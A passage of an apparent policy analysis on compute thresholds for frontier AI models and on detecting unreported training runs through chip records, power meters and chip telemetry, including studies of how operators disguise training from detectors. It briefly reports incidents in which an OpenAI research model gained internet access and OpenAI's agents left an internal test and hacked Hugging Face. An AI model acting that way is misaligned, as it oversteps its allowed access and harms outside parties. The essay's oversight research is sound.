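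A training total also leaves out the computation a model uses once it is running. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers teach this skill largely through reinforcement learning, which counts toward the thresholds in the state laws, but the computation used for each long answer doesn't count toward any training threshold. A company with plenty of chips can therefore let a model that stayed under the threshold work longer and get better results from it.

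### What Anthropic's figure counts

The best evidence for this objection is the statement by Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that most of the company's 2026 Claude models used fewer than 10^26 operations, in many cases considerably fewer. His figure includes post-training, as the legal count does, so adding up all the training stages would not make these models frontier models in the legal sense.

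The word "most" allows exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, another forum user, reads the statement as consistent with Anthropic having used more than 10^26 operations to train its largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5. He thinks some other Opus models fell below that threshold. He is guessing from outside the company, but his guesses are plausible. If he is right, the threshold still covers Anthropic's largest models.

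A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations falls below the state laws' threshold for a frontier model, even if it is the best in the world when it is released. Its developer does not have to publish a transparency report when releasing it or provide a summary of the risks from using it internally. Anthropic publishes detailed safety reports on its models anyway, but a less forthcoming company could choose not to.

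A developer can also keep some of the computation out of the count. Suppose it trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations, keeps it in-house, and uses it to generate 5 trillion tokens of training text for a smaller model. If the large model has 500 billion active weights, generating the text takes about 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 5 × 10^24 operations. Training the smaller model might take another 5 × 10^25. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts the generation of artificial data, which brings the total to 5.5 × 10^25. The state definitions don't mention it, and they don't clearly include the 3 × 10^26 operations used to train the large model. The company could therefore sell the smaller model as below the threshold, although much of its ability came from a training run above it.

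Kaplan's disclosure also casts doubt on outside counts of large models. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025, and Crowell & Moring put the number above 10^26 at only a handful. Researchers have to estimate the computation used for most of these models from hints about chips, dates and prices, and Kaplan says that public estimates for Claude have typically been too high. If outsiders have made the same mistake about other companies, even the handful may be an overestimate. The counts also include only announced models.

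### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. This means that a developer using the latest methods needs a sixth as many operations as a year earlier to reach the same capability. After *t* years, the number of operations that match a run of 10^26 is 10^26 ÷ 6^*t*. With the chips and prices used throughout this comparison, the figures are:

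| Time after the original run | Operations for the same capability | Chips needed for 90 days | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^26 | 32,000 | $140 million |
| One year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 | $23 million |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 | $3.9 million |

After one year, the matching run is below the American threshold but still above the European one, which it drops below after about 15 months. By the end of the second year, a well-funded start-up could easily afford it.

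The rate is uncertain. At threefold a year, the two-year figure would be 1.1 × 10^25, still just high enough for the European rule to apply. Extending the sixfold rate back to October 2023, when President Biden signed the executive order, implies that about 5 × 10^23 operations, or roughly 150 chips running for 90 days, would now achieve what took 10^26 then. That figure is low enough to cast doubt on applying a single rate over three years. Some new methods may also work better in large runs than in small ones, and the leading companies don't publish all of their methods, so a newcomer might need several times as many operations as Anthropic for the same result.

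This last point suggests that the companies with the best methods will fall below the threshold first. Regulators already know most of these companies, including the one Kaplan's statement describes. Unknown developers should follow later, once the methods spread.

The pace of development may also be changing. OpenAI recently published the pre-training loss of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly each one predicts text before any reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted a trend to the figures and found a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it. At those rates, OpenAI's models improved more on this measure in the nine months to November than in the previous three years. The loss alone doesn't show whether OpenAI used many more operations or used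 them better, which a regulator would need to know to set a sensible threshold.

### Two reasons for having a threshold

People who disagree about where to set the threshold often want it for different purposes. If legislators chose 10^26 operations because models of that strength might be dangerous, the threshold should fall over time, since training an equally strong model takes fewer operations each year. If they chose it to cover only the industry's leaders, it should rise as the leaders' training runs grow.

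*California SB 53* (2025) covers the largest models, but in its findings the Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in October to a draft federal bill that would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. He said Anthropic had written the bill. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as predicting that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, he argued that the cutoff would burden smaller developers and so help their better-funded rivals. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he put leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred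 times the cutoff.

Kaplan's statement four days later cast doubt on that comparison. Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, used about half of 10^27 operations, and several models that advanced the frontier used less than a tenth. Sacks is probably right that a threshold of 10^25 would cover more start-ups every year as chips get cheaper. But a threshold high enough to exempt them all would also exempt large models from Anthropic.

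backslashN calls Kaplan's figure "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. Nesov answers that it depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that the methods developed in 2026 are about three times as efficient, so matching it would still take 10^26. On his numbers, the threshold is roughly in the right place today, with little margin for next year.

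### Models that exist before the public hears of them

Even a perfectly chosen threshold would leave the period between training and release uncovered. Two companies showed in late 2026 how much development can happen in that period. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss figures that Cotra and Denain analysed, including those for an unreleased model from that month. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own curve. It showed three unreleased models, dated August, September and November, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

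The August model was therefore about four months old when it first appeared publicly, as a point on a chart. Pachocki and Kaplan showed their curves while debating how companies might pace their own progress. Companies nearly always keep such curves private, and if Pachocki and Kaplan had done so, outsiders would have had no official record of the four models to consult.

Outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic had to inform California about its three models, because a point on a loss curve doesn't show whether each took more than 10^26 operations to train. Above that threshold, the company's confidential summaries had to cover any assessment of the risks from using the models internally, but below it the law required nothing.

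Accidents have also revealed internal work, as the Hugging Face hack did in July. OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53 but asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state's attorney general later subpoenaed the company over a series of incidents, according to CBS News (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). A subpoena is powerful, but officials have to know what to ask about, and in this case they knew because something had already gone wrong.

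In November, OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluating its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and came after a research model gained limited access to the internet. No American law required the company to tell a regulator when that training began, stopped or resumed.

Anthropic unintentionally did something closer to prospective registration. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training its next model until January 2027. Nesov guesses that the run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. The company wanted credit for the delay, but its announcement also told the public roughly when one of the largest training runs in history should begin.

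A developer may have good reasons to keep a model in-house, such as testing it, repairing its faults or securing it against theft, and most people would want a company to hold back a model it considered unsafe. A law that secured public reports by pushing companies to release models sooner would do harm. The present rules have the opposite, milder fault, since a company can avoid the transparency report by never releasing the model.

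The delay also makes a fixed compute threshold less effective as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a company finishes a run of 10^26 operations, uses the model privately for a year and then announces it. If the compute needed to match a model falls sixfold a year, a rival with equally good methods could by then match it with 1.7 × 10^25 operations and would not have to report the run under American law. Officials would have had no warning while the capability was rare and expensive, and their rule would no longer cover it once it became common.

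Some companies propose to publish more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that outsiders cannot see what happens inside these labs and proposes three regular measurements: how much AI research AI itself carries out, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A sudden shift of computing power towards training might hint at a large run. But the measurements would be voluntary, and company-wide totals would not identify individual models.

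### Other triggers and what they cost

Lowering the American threshold to 10^25 would be the simplest change, but at sixfold a year, the old problem would return in about 15 months. The lower threshold would also cover runs costing about $14 million. Sacks's objection has force for these runs, because an audit or a full safety framework is a heavy burden for a company of that size, though a notice of a few lines is not. The law could require everyone above 10^25 to file the short notice that the European Commission requires, and keep the expensive duties for larger developers.

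Legislators could instead let an agency adjust the threshold. The California Legislature tried this in SB 1047, a vetoed bill that would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year from 2027, subject to a board's approval. An early draft of SB 53 let the attorney general revise the definition of a large developer, according to the California State Assembly. Under the final law, the Department of Technology only advises the legislature each year on what to change. An adjustable threshold would stay more current, but companies would have to plan runs without knowing the next year's rule, and the threshold could still be off by a factor of six just before each annual update. The agency would also need to know how much capability companies get from their computing operations. Even specialists had misjudged this for Claude until December.

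Tests based on money don't depend on algorithms, and accountants already produce most of the figures they need. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists several: a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, or more than $500 million a year in either AI research spending or AI revenue. It also lists 500 AI staff and an adjustable threshold of 10^26 operations. The spending and fundraising tests would cover a rich laboratory with no customers, which the revenue tests in the state laws miss.

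But these tests identify companies, and a small company can still do important work. A developer could rent the chips for 21 of the one-year-later runs in the table, at $23 million each, and remain below $500 million. The dollar amounts also tend to reflect bargaining as much as risk. The California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists a higher revenue threshold for large developers among the changes made to satisfy the bill's opponents.

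A capability test comes closest to measuring what governments worry about. The ballot measure would require one in addition to its tests of size. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes a similar proposal, under which a new state commission would define the capability threshold. Timing is a problem because a developer can't run the test until it has something to test. Someone also has to choose the questions, keep them secret from developers and replace them as models improve. A company that wants to stay off the register also has an incentive to score poorly.

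Basing notification on pre-training loss might avoid the timing problem. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A government could similarly require a notice when a model's loss falls below a set value. Developers can forecast loss before a large run and measure it during one. Kaplan says loss also helps predict how strong a model will be after pre-training, but he warns that it has several drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. OpenAI measured its own loss on text from its private codebase, so its numbers are of little use to another company. A specialised biological model could also be dangerous even if it predicted ordinary text badly.

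The European Commission can designate a model that falls outside the general rule. This is useful when a released model turns out to be more capable than the number of computing operations used to train it suggested, but officials can't designate a model they have never heard of.

The easiest way to close the gap that Kaplan revealed is probably to make the threshold depend on the company. Once a developer has trained one model above 10^26 operations, it could be required to list every later run above, say, 10^24, whether or not it plans a release. A run of 10^24 operations takes about 320 chips for 90 days and costs $1.4 million. A leading company might do dozens of these a year, but it already tracks them to allocate its chips, so listing them would take little work. This rule would have covered Anthropic's smaller Claude models, assuming that Nesov is right about the larger ones. It would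 miss a new company that reached the frontier without ever doing a run above 10^26, so a lower general threshold is still necessary to cover that case.

### Trial law has exemptions too

Many medical studies can also be legally left off ClinicalTrials.gov. Besides phase 1 drug trials, American law exempts small feasibility studies of medical devices. It also generally does not cover trials of psychotherapy or surgical technique that involve no regulated drug or device.

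The phase 1 exemption is the closest parallel to the gap in AI law, because it covers the stage when researchers know least about how a drug will affect people. But the FDA usually has a confidential application for such a trial, whereas American law has no equivalent for an AI model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

Medicine has also narrowed its exemptions without new legislation. Journal editors at first left most phase 1 trials out of their registration policy, then included those starting from July 2008. Medicine's legal categories are also stable. A phase 1 trial in 2026 is much the same kind of study as one in 2007, when Congress passed the law, whereas the AI models that a developer can build with 10^26 operations become more capable every year, even if the statute doesn't change.

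## How could an unreported run be found?

Governments that ask for notice of training runs have mostly had to trust developers to report them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compared the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and Britain's voluntary testing arrangements. None had an independent technical way to confirm that developers had disclosed the runs they should have. The American state laws don't have one either.

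To find an unreported run, a government needs records made by someone other than the developer. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 chips and 45 MW for three months, so it should leave many such records with the chip sellers, the electricity supplier and the officials who approved the building. But these records mostly show that a cluster exists, and the largest clusters are already publicly known. An investigator would still have to work out whether a known cluster was training a new model or using an already trained one to answer users' requests.

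| Record | Who holds it | What it shows | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Manufacturers and buyers | How many chips each company bought | Where the chips are, who rents them and why |
| Chip locations | Nobody yet, though a regulator could build a register | Roughly where each chip is | What the chip is computing |
| Cloud accounts | Cloud providers | Each customer's chips and hours | The customer's use of other providers, or of its own chips |
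| Building permits | Local governments | Planned buildings, generators and turbines | Which chips the owner installed, and who uses them |
| Satellite images | Imaging companies and governments | Construction, cooling equipment and power lines | Whether the site is used for AI at all |
| Electricity bills | Utilities | How much power a site draws, and how steadily | Whether the power goes to training or serving |
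| Rapid power readings | Whoever installs the meter | A rhythm typical of training | The size of the run, or which model it produces |
| Chip readings | Whoever operates the chips | The kind of work each chip is doing | Anything reliable, if the operator can alter them |

Developers can also disguise training or spread it across distant sites, which makes all of these records less reliable.

### Chip sales and locations

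A government that wants to count AI chips can start with very few companies, because TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors and three firms make the high-speed memory that goes with them. Finding out who has the chips now is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's estimates, which trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to named companies. Another 1.1 million went to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of those 3.4 million too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

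The million chips are only 5% of the total, but if each were as fast as the one in the scale example, together they could carry out about 30 runs of 10^26 operations at once. They almost certainly don't belong to a single owner, so a million is a rather high upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

Epoch AI works from company earnings, analysts' estimates and press reports, but a regulator could get better data by asking chip manufacturers for their customer lists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that would ban the largest runs, relies on such sales records. It argues that even a classified government project will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels. Smuggled chips are an exception, and Epoch AI excludes them from its main figures for China and estimates them separately.

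Even a perfect list of buyers would not show where the chips are or who uses them. When OpenAI rents chips from Microsoft, Epoch AI's ownership figures count them as Microsoft's. Location is the easier of the two to establish. Ansari describes a system in which a chip replies to coded messages from servers at known positions. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is near the server. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million over several years. This would help catch smugglers, but not a developer that trains an unreported model on chips that are where they should be.

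### Cloud customers' accounts

Cloud providers already record which chips each customer rents, for how long, and how the chips are connected, because they need this information for billing and fraud prevention. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a few firms hold a large share of these records. The 2023 executive order would have used such records only for foreign customers.

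Ansari describes a proposal in which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approached a legal threshold. They would not need to look at the customer's code or data. With the chips in the scale example, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. If an unknown start-up passed 35 million, its provider could ask what it was doing. This is probably the best available way to find a new developer that rents its chips.

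The same count is almost useless for the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. With that many chips, the company would use 69 million chip-hours in about 40 hours, and an unreported run on 32,000 chips would take up less than 2% of its capacity. OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split about evenly between serving users and research (including training), but Epoch AI knows this only from reported figures. Even an exact figure for research would not reveal a large run, because most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 was used for experiments rather than final training runs.

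The accounts are also less independent for some developers than for others. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so a regulator can check their reports against their providers' records. Google DeepMind mostly uses chips that belong to its parent company, so Google's account of how they were used would effectively come from the developer.

### Permits, satellite images and electricity bills

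Outsiders can find a large data centre without anyone's cooperation. Epoch AI starts with news reports, company announcements and social media, then searches satellite images for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers looked through images of the area, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Permits add detail, because diesel generators pollute the air and usually need approval. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates of the power each building could draw, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

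In September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites. By 3 December, Epoch AI estimated that its list included 46% of the world's AI computing power, though the share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. It says it may miss sites below 100 MW because fewer people write about them. A capable research group could therefore overlook the 45 MW cluster in the scale example.

A government that searched systematically could probably find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical limit for satellites at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. They rely on a single test, in which image-recognition software identified every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Sites below 10 MW can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket. At this limit, satellites could detect a site running a 90-day training run at the American threshold, but not one at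 the European threshold, which needs only 4.5 MW. More efficient training will make detection harder. In the earlier calculation, a developer could match the capability of a 10^26 run a year later with 5,400 chips, which would draw about 7.6 MW.

Satellite images also reveal little about what happens inside a data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers them unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. Infrared images may show that a data centre is in use, because its temperature stays steady all day. Some data centres are hard to identify from above. Amazon's standard design, for example, has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

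Electricity bills have similar limits. A data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, unlike an office or a shop, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency miners. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, with capacities of up to 500 MW each. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, few enough for a government to visit all those on its territory. At 0.1 MW, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, among millions of commercial buildings with similar loads. A run at the executive order's old threshold for biological models would draw even less power.

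### Why an electricity bill cannot count operations

Since every operation uses energy, an investigator might hope to calculate the amount of computation from a cluster's power use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show why this is difficult. They consider an operator that declares some work, and a verifier with a trustworthy meter who wants to know whether the operator did any more. The energy on the meter is:

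total energy = (declared operations × energy per declared operation) + (hidden operations × energy per hidden operation) + overhead

The verifier knows the total energy used and the number of declared operations. But the energy per operation varies with the kind of arithmetic and the data, so a high total may mean either that the company ran hidden operations or that the declared ones used a lot of energy. Suppose each operation uses between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy, ignoring overhead. If a company declares 100 operations, the verifier has to accept any total up to 120 units. If the declared operations really used only 80 units, the company could use the other 40 to run 50 hidden operations at 0.8 units each.

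Kimpson and colleagues measured the real ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. They then calculated how much hidden work a meter could fail to rule out, as a share of what the machine could do at full speed. The cluster of 32,000 chips in the scale example could perform at most 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If its chips behaved like A100s, the results would mean:

- **Worst case for the verifier (116%):** up to 2.9 × 10^26 hidden operations
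- **A work schedule designed to fool the meter (at least 41%):** about 10^26
- **The most extra checks the study allows (5.9%):** up to 1.5 × 10^25

The first share can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. The second figure equals an entire reportable run under American rules. The third is a large improvement, but it depends on further restrictions and on the verifier being able to rerun some of the declared work, which requires much closer access than reading a meter. Even then, the hidden work could exceed the European threshold.

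### Detecting training by its rhythm

A power meter is more useful if the verifier looks at how the load changes from moment to moment. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, then exchange their results before starting the next step. Power use rises during the calculation and falls during the exchange, about once a second. A cluster that serves users handles a changing mix of requests, so its power use fluctuates without this regular cycle.

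In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a detector for this rhythm. They had no measurements from a full data centre, so they simulated them. They adapted a published model of training, which engineers use to study the effect of AI on electricity grids, and wrote their own model of serving. In the training model, chips spend 55–80% of each cycle calculating, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. In the standard set-up, one large job used 90% of the power available for AI work, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The detector had to classify the large job as training or serving.

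The rhythm of a real run drifts, because one slow or overheated chip holds up all the others. A test that looks for a single fixed frequency soon loses it. The new detector follows the frequency as it moves, using a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves:

1. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. For each frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It compares each strength with the frame's median and takes the logarithm of the ratio.
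3. It chooses one frequency in each frame so that the total score is as high as possible, deducting a point for every step of 1/16 of a cycle per second between neighbouring frames.
4. It divides the total by the number of frames and reports training if the average is above about 0.91, a level that only 1% of the simulated records without a large training run exceed.

A steady rhythm 2.7 times as strong as the median would score 1 in every frame and set off the detector. In an example with only serving, the best path the detector found scored 0.73.

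When the operator did not try to hide the training runs, the detector found every run whose rhythm drifted little or moderately and 96% of those that drifted most, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The better of two fixed-frequency tests found 98% of runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when it drifted moderately.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A meter that averaged over a full second did no better, because the rise and fall in power use largely cancelled out. Ordinary electricity bills cover much longer periods, so they can't be used for this test. The equipment is modest, but somebody has to install it on the site's power supply and protect it from tampering.

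Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight types of concealment at various strengths, for a total of 46 combinations. The detector still caught at least 95% of runs in 43 of them. The most effective disguise hid 73% of five-minute recordings, so they combined the evidence from a whole day. They compared each recording's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated recordings without a large training run and calculated *p*, roughly the share of simulated recordings that scored at least as high. They converted *p* into a weight of evidence, 1 ÷ (2√*p*), and multiplied the weights together as the day went on. The alarm goes off when the product passes 1,000. A score that only 1% of recordings without a large training run would reach has a weight of 5, so five such scores in a row would set off the alarm.

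This test caught 44% of runs within an hour and 87% within a day against the strongest concealment, with an intended false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Watching for longer would not catch most of the remaining 13%, because in those runs the evidence did not build up on average. In a small experiment, an operator using this concealment needed 93% more computation to train an equally good model. If that held for a run of 10^26 operations, the operator would need about 62,000 chips for 90 days instead of 32,000. The model in the experiment had only 30 million weights, so the extra computation needed for a frontier model could be quite different.

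Nobody has tested the detector on a real data centre, and Kimpson and colleagues did not check their simulation's model of serving against measured power use. The detector responds to a regular rhythm in power use, which things other than training can also produce. The power controls on a single A100 produce one, and servers that process large batches of requests might too. A real site might therefore set off many more false alarms than the simulated one. The detector also doesn't measure how many operations a run uses, so it cannot show whether a company with permission for small training runs has started one that is too large.

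### Reading the chips directly

Nvidia's chips constantly report their power use, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and similar measurements. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine of these once a second, which does not noticeably slow the chip or reveal the model's weights or data. They made 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200: 867 of training, 352 of serving and 185 of other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. They tried to disguise 421 of the training runs.

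They then trained software to classify the readings. It divides them into short windows, usually 30 seconds long, and calculates 166 statistics for each, including averages, variation and repeating patterns. It then combines the results of 400 decision trees to determine whether the chip is training a model. The version intended for practical use first determines whether the work is AI at all, then whether it is training. The second step ignores absolute levels of power and memory, so an operator can't avoid detection just by matching the levels of a typical serving chip.

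The software classified 98.2% of cases correctly. It found 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight types of chip and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99.4% accurate on undisguised work. The software can detect training because a model learning from a piece of text has to process it and then calculate how to change its weights, which takes about three times as much computation as processing the text alone.

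Rahman and Tajdari tested concealment over five rounds, inventing new disguises in each and then retraining the software to recognise them. After retraining, the software caught every disguise it had seen. Its detection rate averaged 95.2% on types it had not seen when the evader did not know how it worked. Detection was hardest when the evader could study an earlier version of the software, with averages of 87% for one family of new disguises and only 43% for another. The software did better when several chips worked together, as they always do in frontier training, and caught at least 99.6% of those disguised runs.

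However, the largest test used eight chips in one machine, whereas a run of 10^26 operations might use tens of thousands across many machines. All the chips came from Nvidia, so the results may not apply to chips from other makers, such as Google. The figures also assume that the readings are genuine. A cloud provider checking a customer can usually trust readings from its own machines, but a regulator checking a developer that owns its chips would rely on software the developer controls. Rahman and Tajdari say chips would need tamper-resistant readings, a secure way to send them, and protection for the monitoring software.

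Chips that reliably count their own operations are further off. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the mechanisms, then another four years to get them into enough data centres. By then, a threshold fixed today would be badly out of date.

With an outside sensor, there is no need to trust the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, serving and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not seen. When training was disguised, the software detected at least 99% of it under three of the four methods tested and between 48% and 88% under the fourth. Adding a special rule raised detection under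 the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

These measurements come from a real chip, so in one respect they are better evidence than a simulation. But Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, and a verifier would have to open the servers to fit the probes. A meter on the building's power supply is much easier to install and covers thousands of chips. A sensible system might use that meter all the time and, if it raised an alarm, put probes on a sample of chips.

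### How often would an alarm be right?

When Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026, no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. The October study by Kimpson and colleagues gave one for simulated data. Even a rate as low as 0.1% can matter, depending on how many of the monitored clusters are running unreported training.

Suppose a regulator monitors 100,000 runs that operators have declared as serving, and one in 1,000 is really hidden training. At the rates for the strongest concealment:

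- Hidden training runs: 100, of which the meter catches 87
- Honest runs: 99,900, of which about 100 set off a false alarm
- Share of alarms that are right: 87 ÷ (87 + 100) ≈ 47%

So an alarm would be wrong slightly more often than right. The simulated test produced three false alarms in 2,000 honest runs, or 0.15%. That is consistent with the intended 0.1%, but if the true rate were 0.15%, only 37% of alarms would be right. If a regulator treated every flag from the chip-reading software as an accusation, only about 3% of the accusations would be right, given the software's 98.9% detection rate and 3.06% false alarm rate.

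The power meter's alarms would be much more reliable if the regulator chose its targets well. If one monitored run in 100 were hidden training, 90% of the alarms would be right. Records of chip sales, permits and cloud accounts cannot identify training, but they are worth collecting because they can help the regulator direct the meters towards companies that have far more chips than their declared work requires. A tip from an employee or an outside evaluator could do the same.

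In either case, someone has to inspect the site before the government accuses anyone. An inspector could ask which jobs were running when the alarm went off, compare the answer with the company's logs, and have the company rerun part of the declared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests checking data centre designs for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Ansari considers physical inspection ready to use now, but it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. A 90-day run leaves time for a visit after an alarm if the inspectors already have the legal right to enter.

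## What would make developers report, and who could check the entries?

Having developers report their training runs costs far less than detecting the runs through inspections, power meters or satellite images. Medical researchers register their trials mostly because someone they will need later, usually a journal editor, may turn them away if they don't. AI developers don't depend on anyone in quite the same way, and the fines for not reporting are small.

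### Medicine's checkpoints and their nearest AI counterparts

| In medicine | What they can do about an unregistered trial | Nearest AI counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics committee | Withhold approval before anyone joins | A company's own safety committee | No outsider has to approve a run or keep a record of the plan |
| Funder | Make registration a condition of the money | Investors | No rule tells them to ask |
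| Drug regulator | Refuse a licence | The European Commission, for models on the European market | The United States has no equivalent |
| Journal | Reject the paper | Customers, if the law made them check | Companies publish their own results |
| Participants | Complain, or talk to a reporter | None, though employees come closest | Nobody outside the company takes part in training |
| Rival researchers | Compare the register with published papers | Rival companies, and research groups such as Epoch AI | They have no public entries to compare |

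The lack of an ethics committee probably matters most, because a committee creates a record before the experiment begins. OpenAI has something similar in its Safety and Security Committee, which is an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* by Transluce, a nonprofit lab that evaluates AI models. But medical researchers usually need their committee's approval to start, while no American law makes an AI developer show anyone its training plan. This is a bigger weakness than the committee's place inside the organisation, since many medical ethics committees also belong to the university or hospital they supervise.

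Patients generally know that they are in a clinical trial, but training runs have no real counterpart to these participants, and a run can begin and end without anyone outside the company noticing. California's law protects whistleblowing employees, but New York's did not when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* compared the two.

### Who could turn away an unregistered developer?

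McKernon and colleagues would enforce registration mainly through customers, who could lawfully use only registered models, with fines as a backup. A bank or hospital has little reason to break the law for its supplier. But when a company builds a model for its own engineers, there is no outside customer to ask for proof of registration.

New York bars companies from operating a frontier model without a disclosure statement, even for internal use, but a single filing covers every model the company operates.

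American rules on dangerous pathogens come closer to what AI would need. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, as McKernon and colleagues describe it, a laboratory must register if it handles certain substances, whether or not it sells anything. It lists the substances and the people with access to them, and inspectors verify this information. The AI equivalent would be a ban on running any unregistered frontier model, backed by inspections. However, inspectors would probably find it harder to identify one model among hundreds on a company's servers than to identify anthrax in a laboratory freezer.

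**Cloud providers.** A cloud provider can act earlier than a developer's customers can, since a developer that rents chips needs them before training starts. The provider could require a registration number before renting out 32,000 chips for 90 days. This is the best available check on an unknown start-up, and it works even if the start-up never plans to release the model. Like a count of chip-hours, it is much weaker against the largest developers, which already have their chips on long contracts or, like Google, own them. Providers also have a commercial reason not to question their largest customers too closely.

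**Insurers.** An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that had not registered its training runs, or refuse to pay a claim if the developer had concealed a run when applying for cover. This would put pressure on small companies that need insurance to win contracts, but less on the largest developers, which can bear many losses themselves. A model used only inside the company also leads to few claims from outsiders until something goes badly wrong, as when OpenAI's agents left an internal test and hacked Hugging Face. Officials would probably already know about the model by then.

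**Auditors.** Unlike the other three, an auditor can see inside the company. Even a financial auditor might notice a $140 million bill for chips, though perhaps not at a company that spends billions on them. A safety auditor could compare the register with the company's internal list of runs and refuse to sign if one were missing. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 don't include this comparison.

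Auditors also need to be independent of the companies they check. In September 2026 Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic is paying for its own evaluation but says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026).

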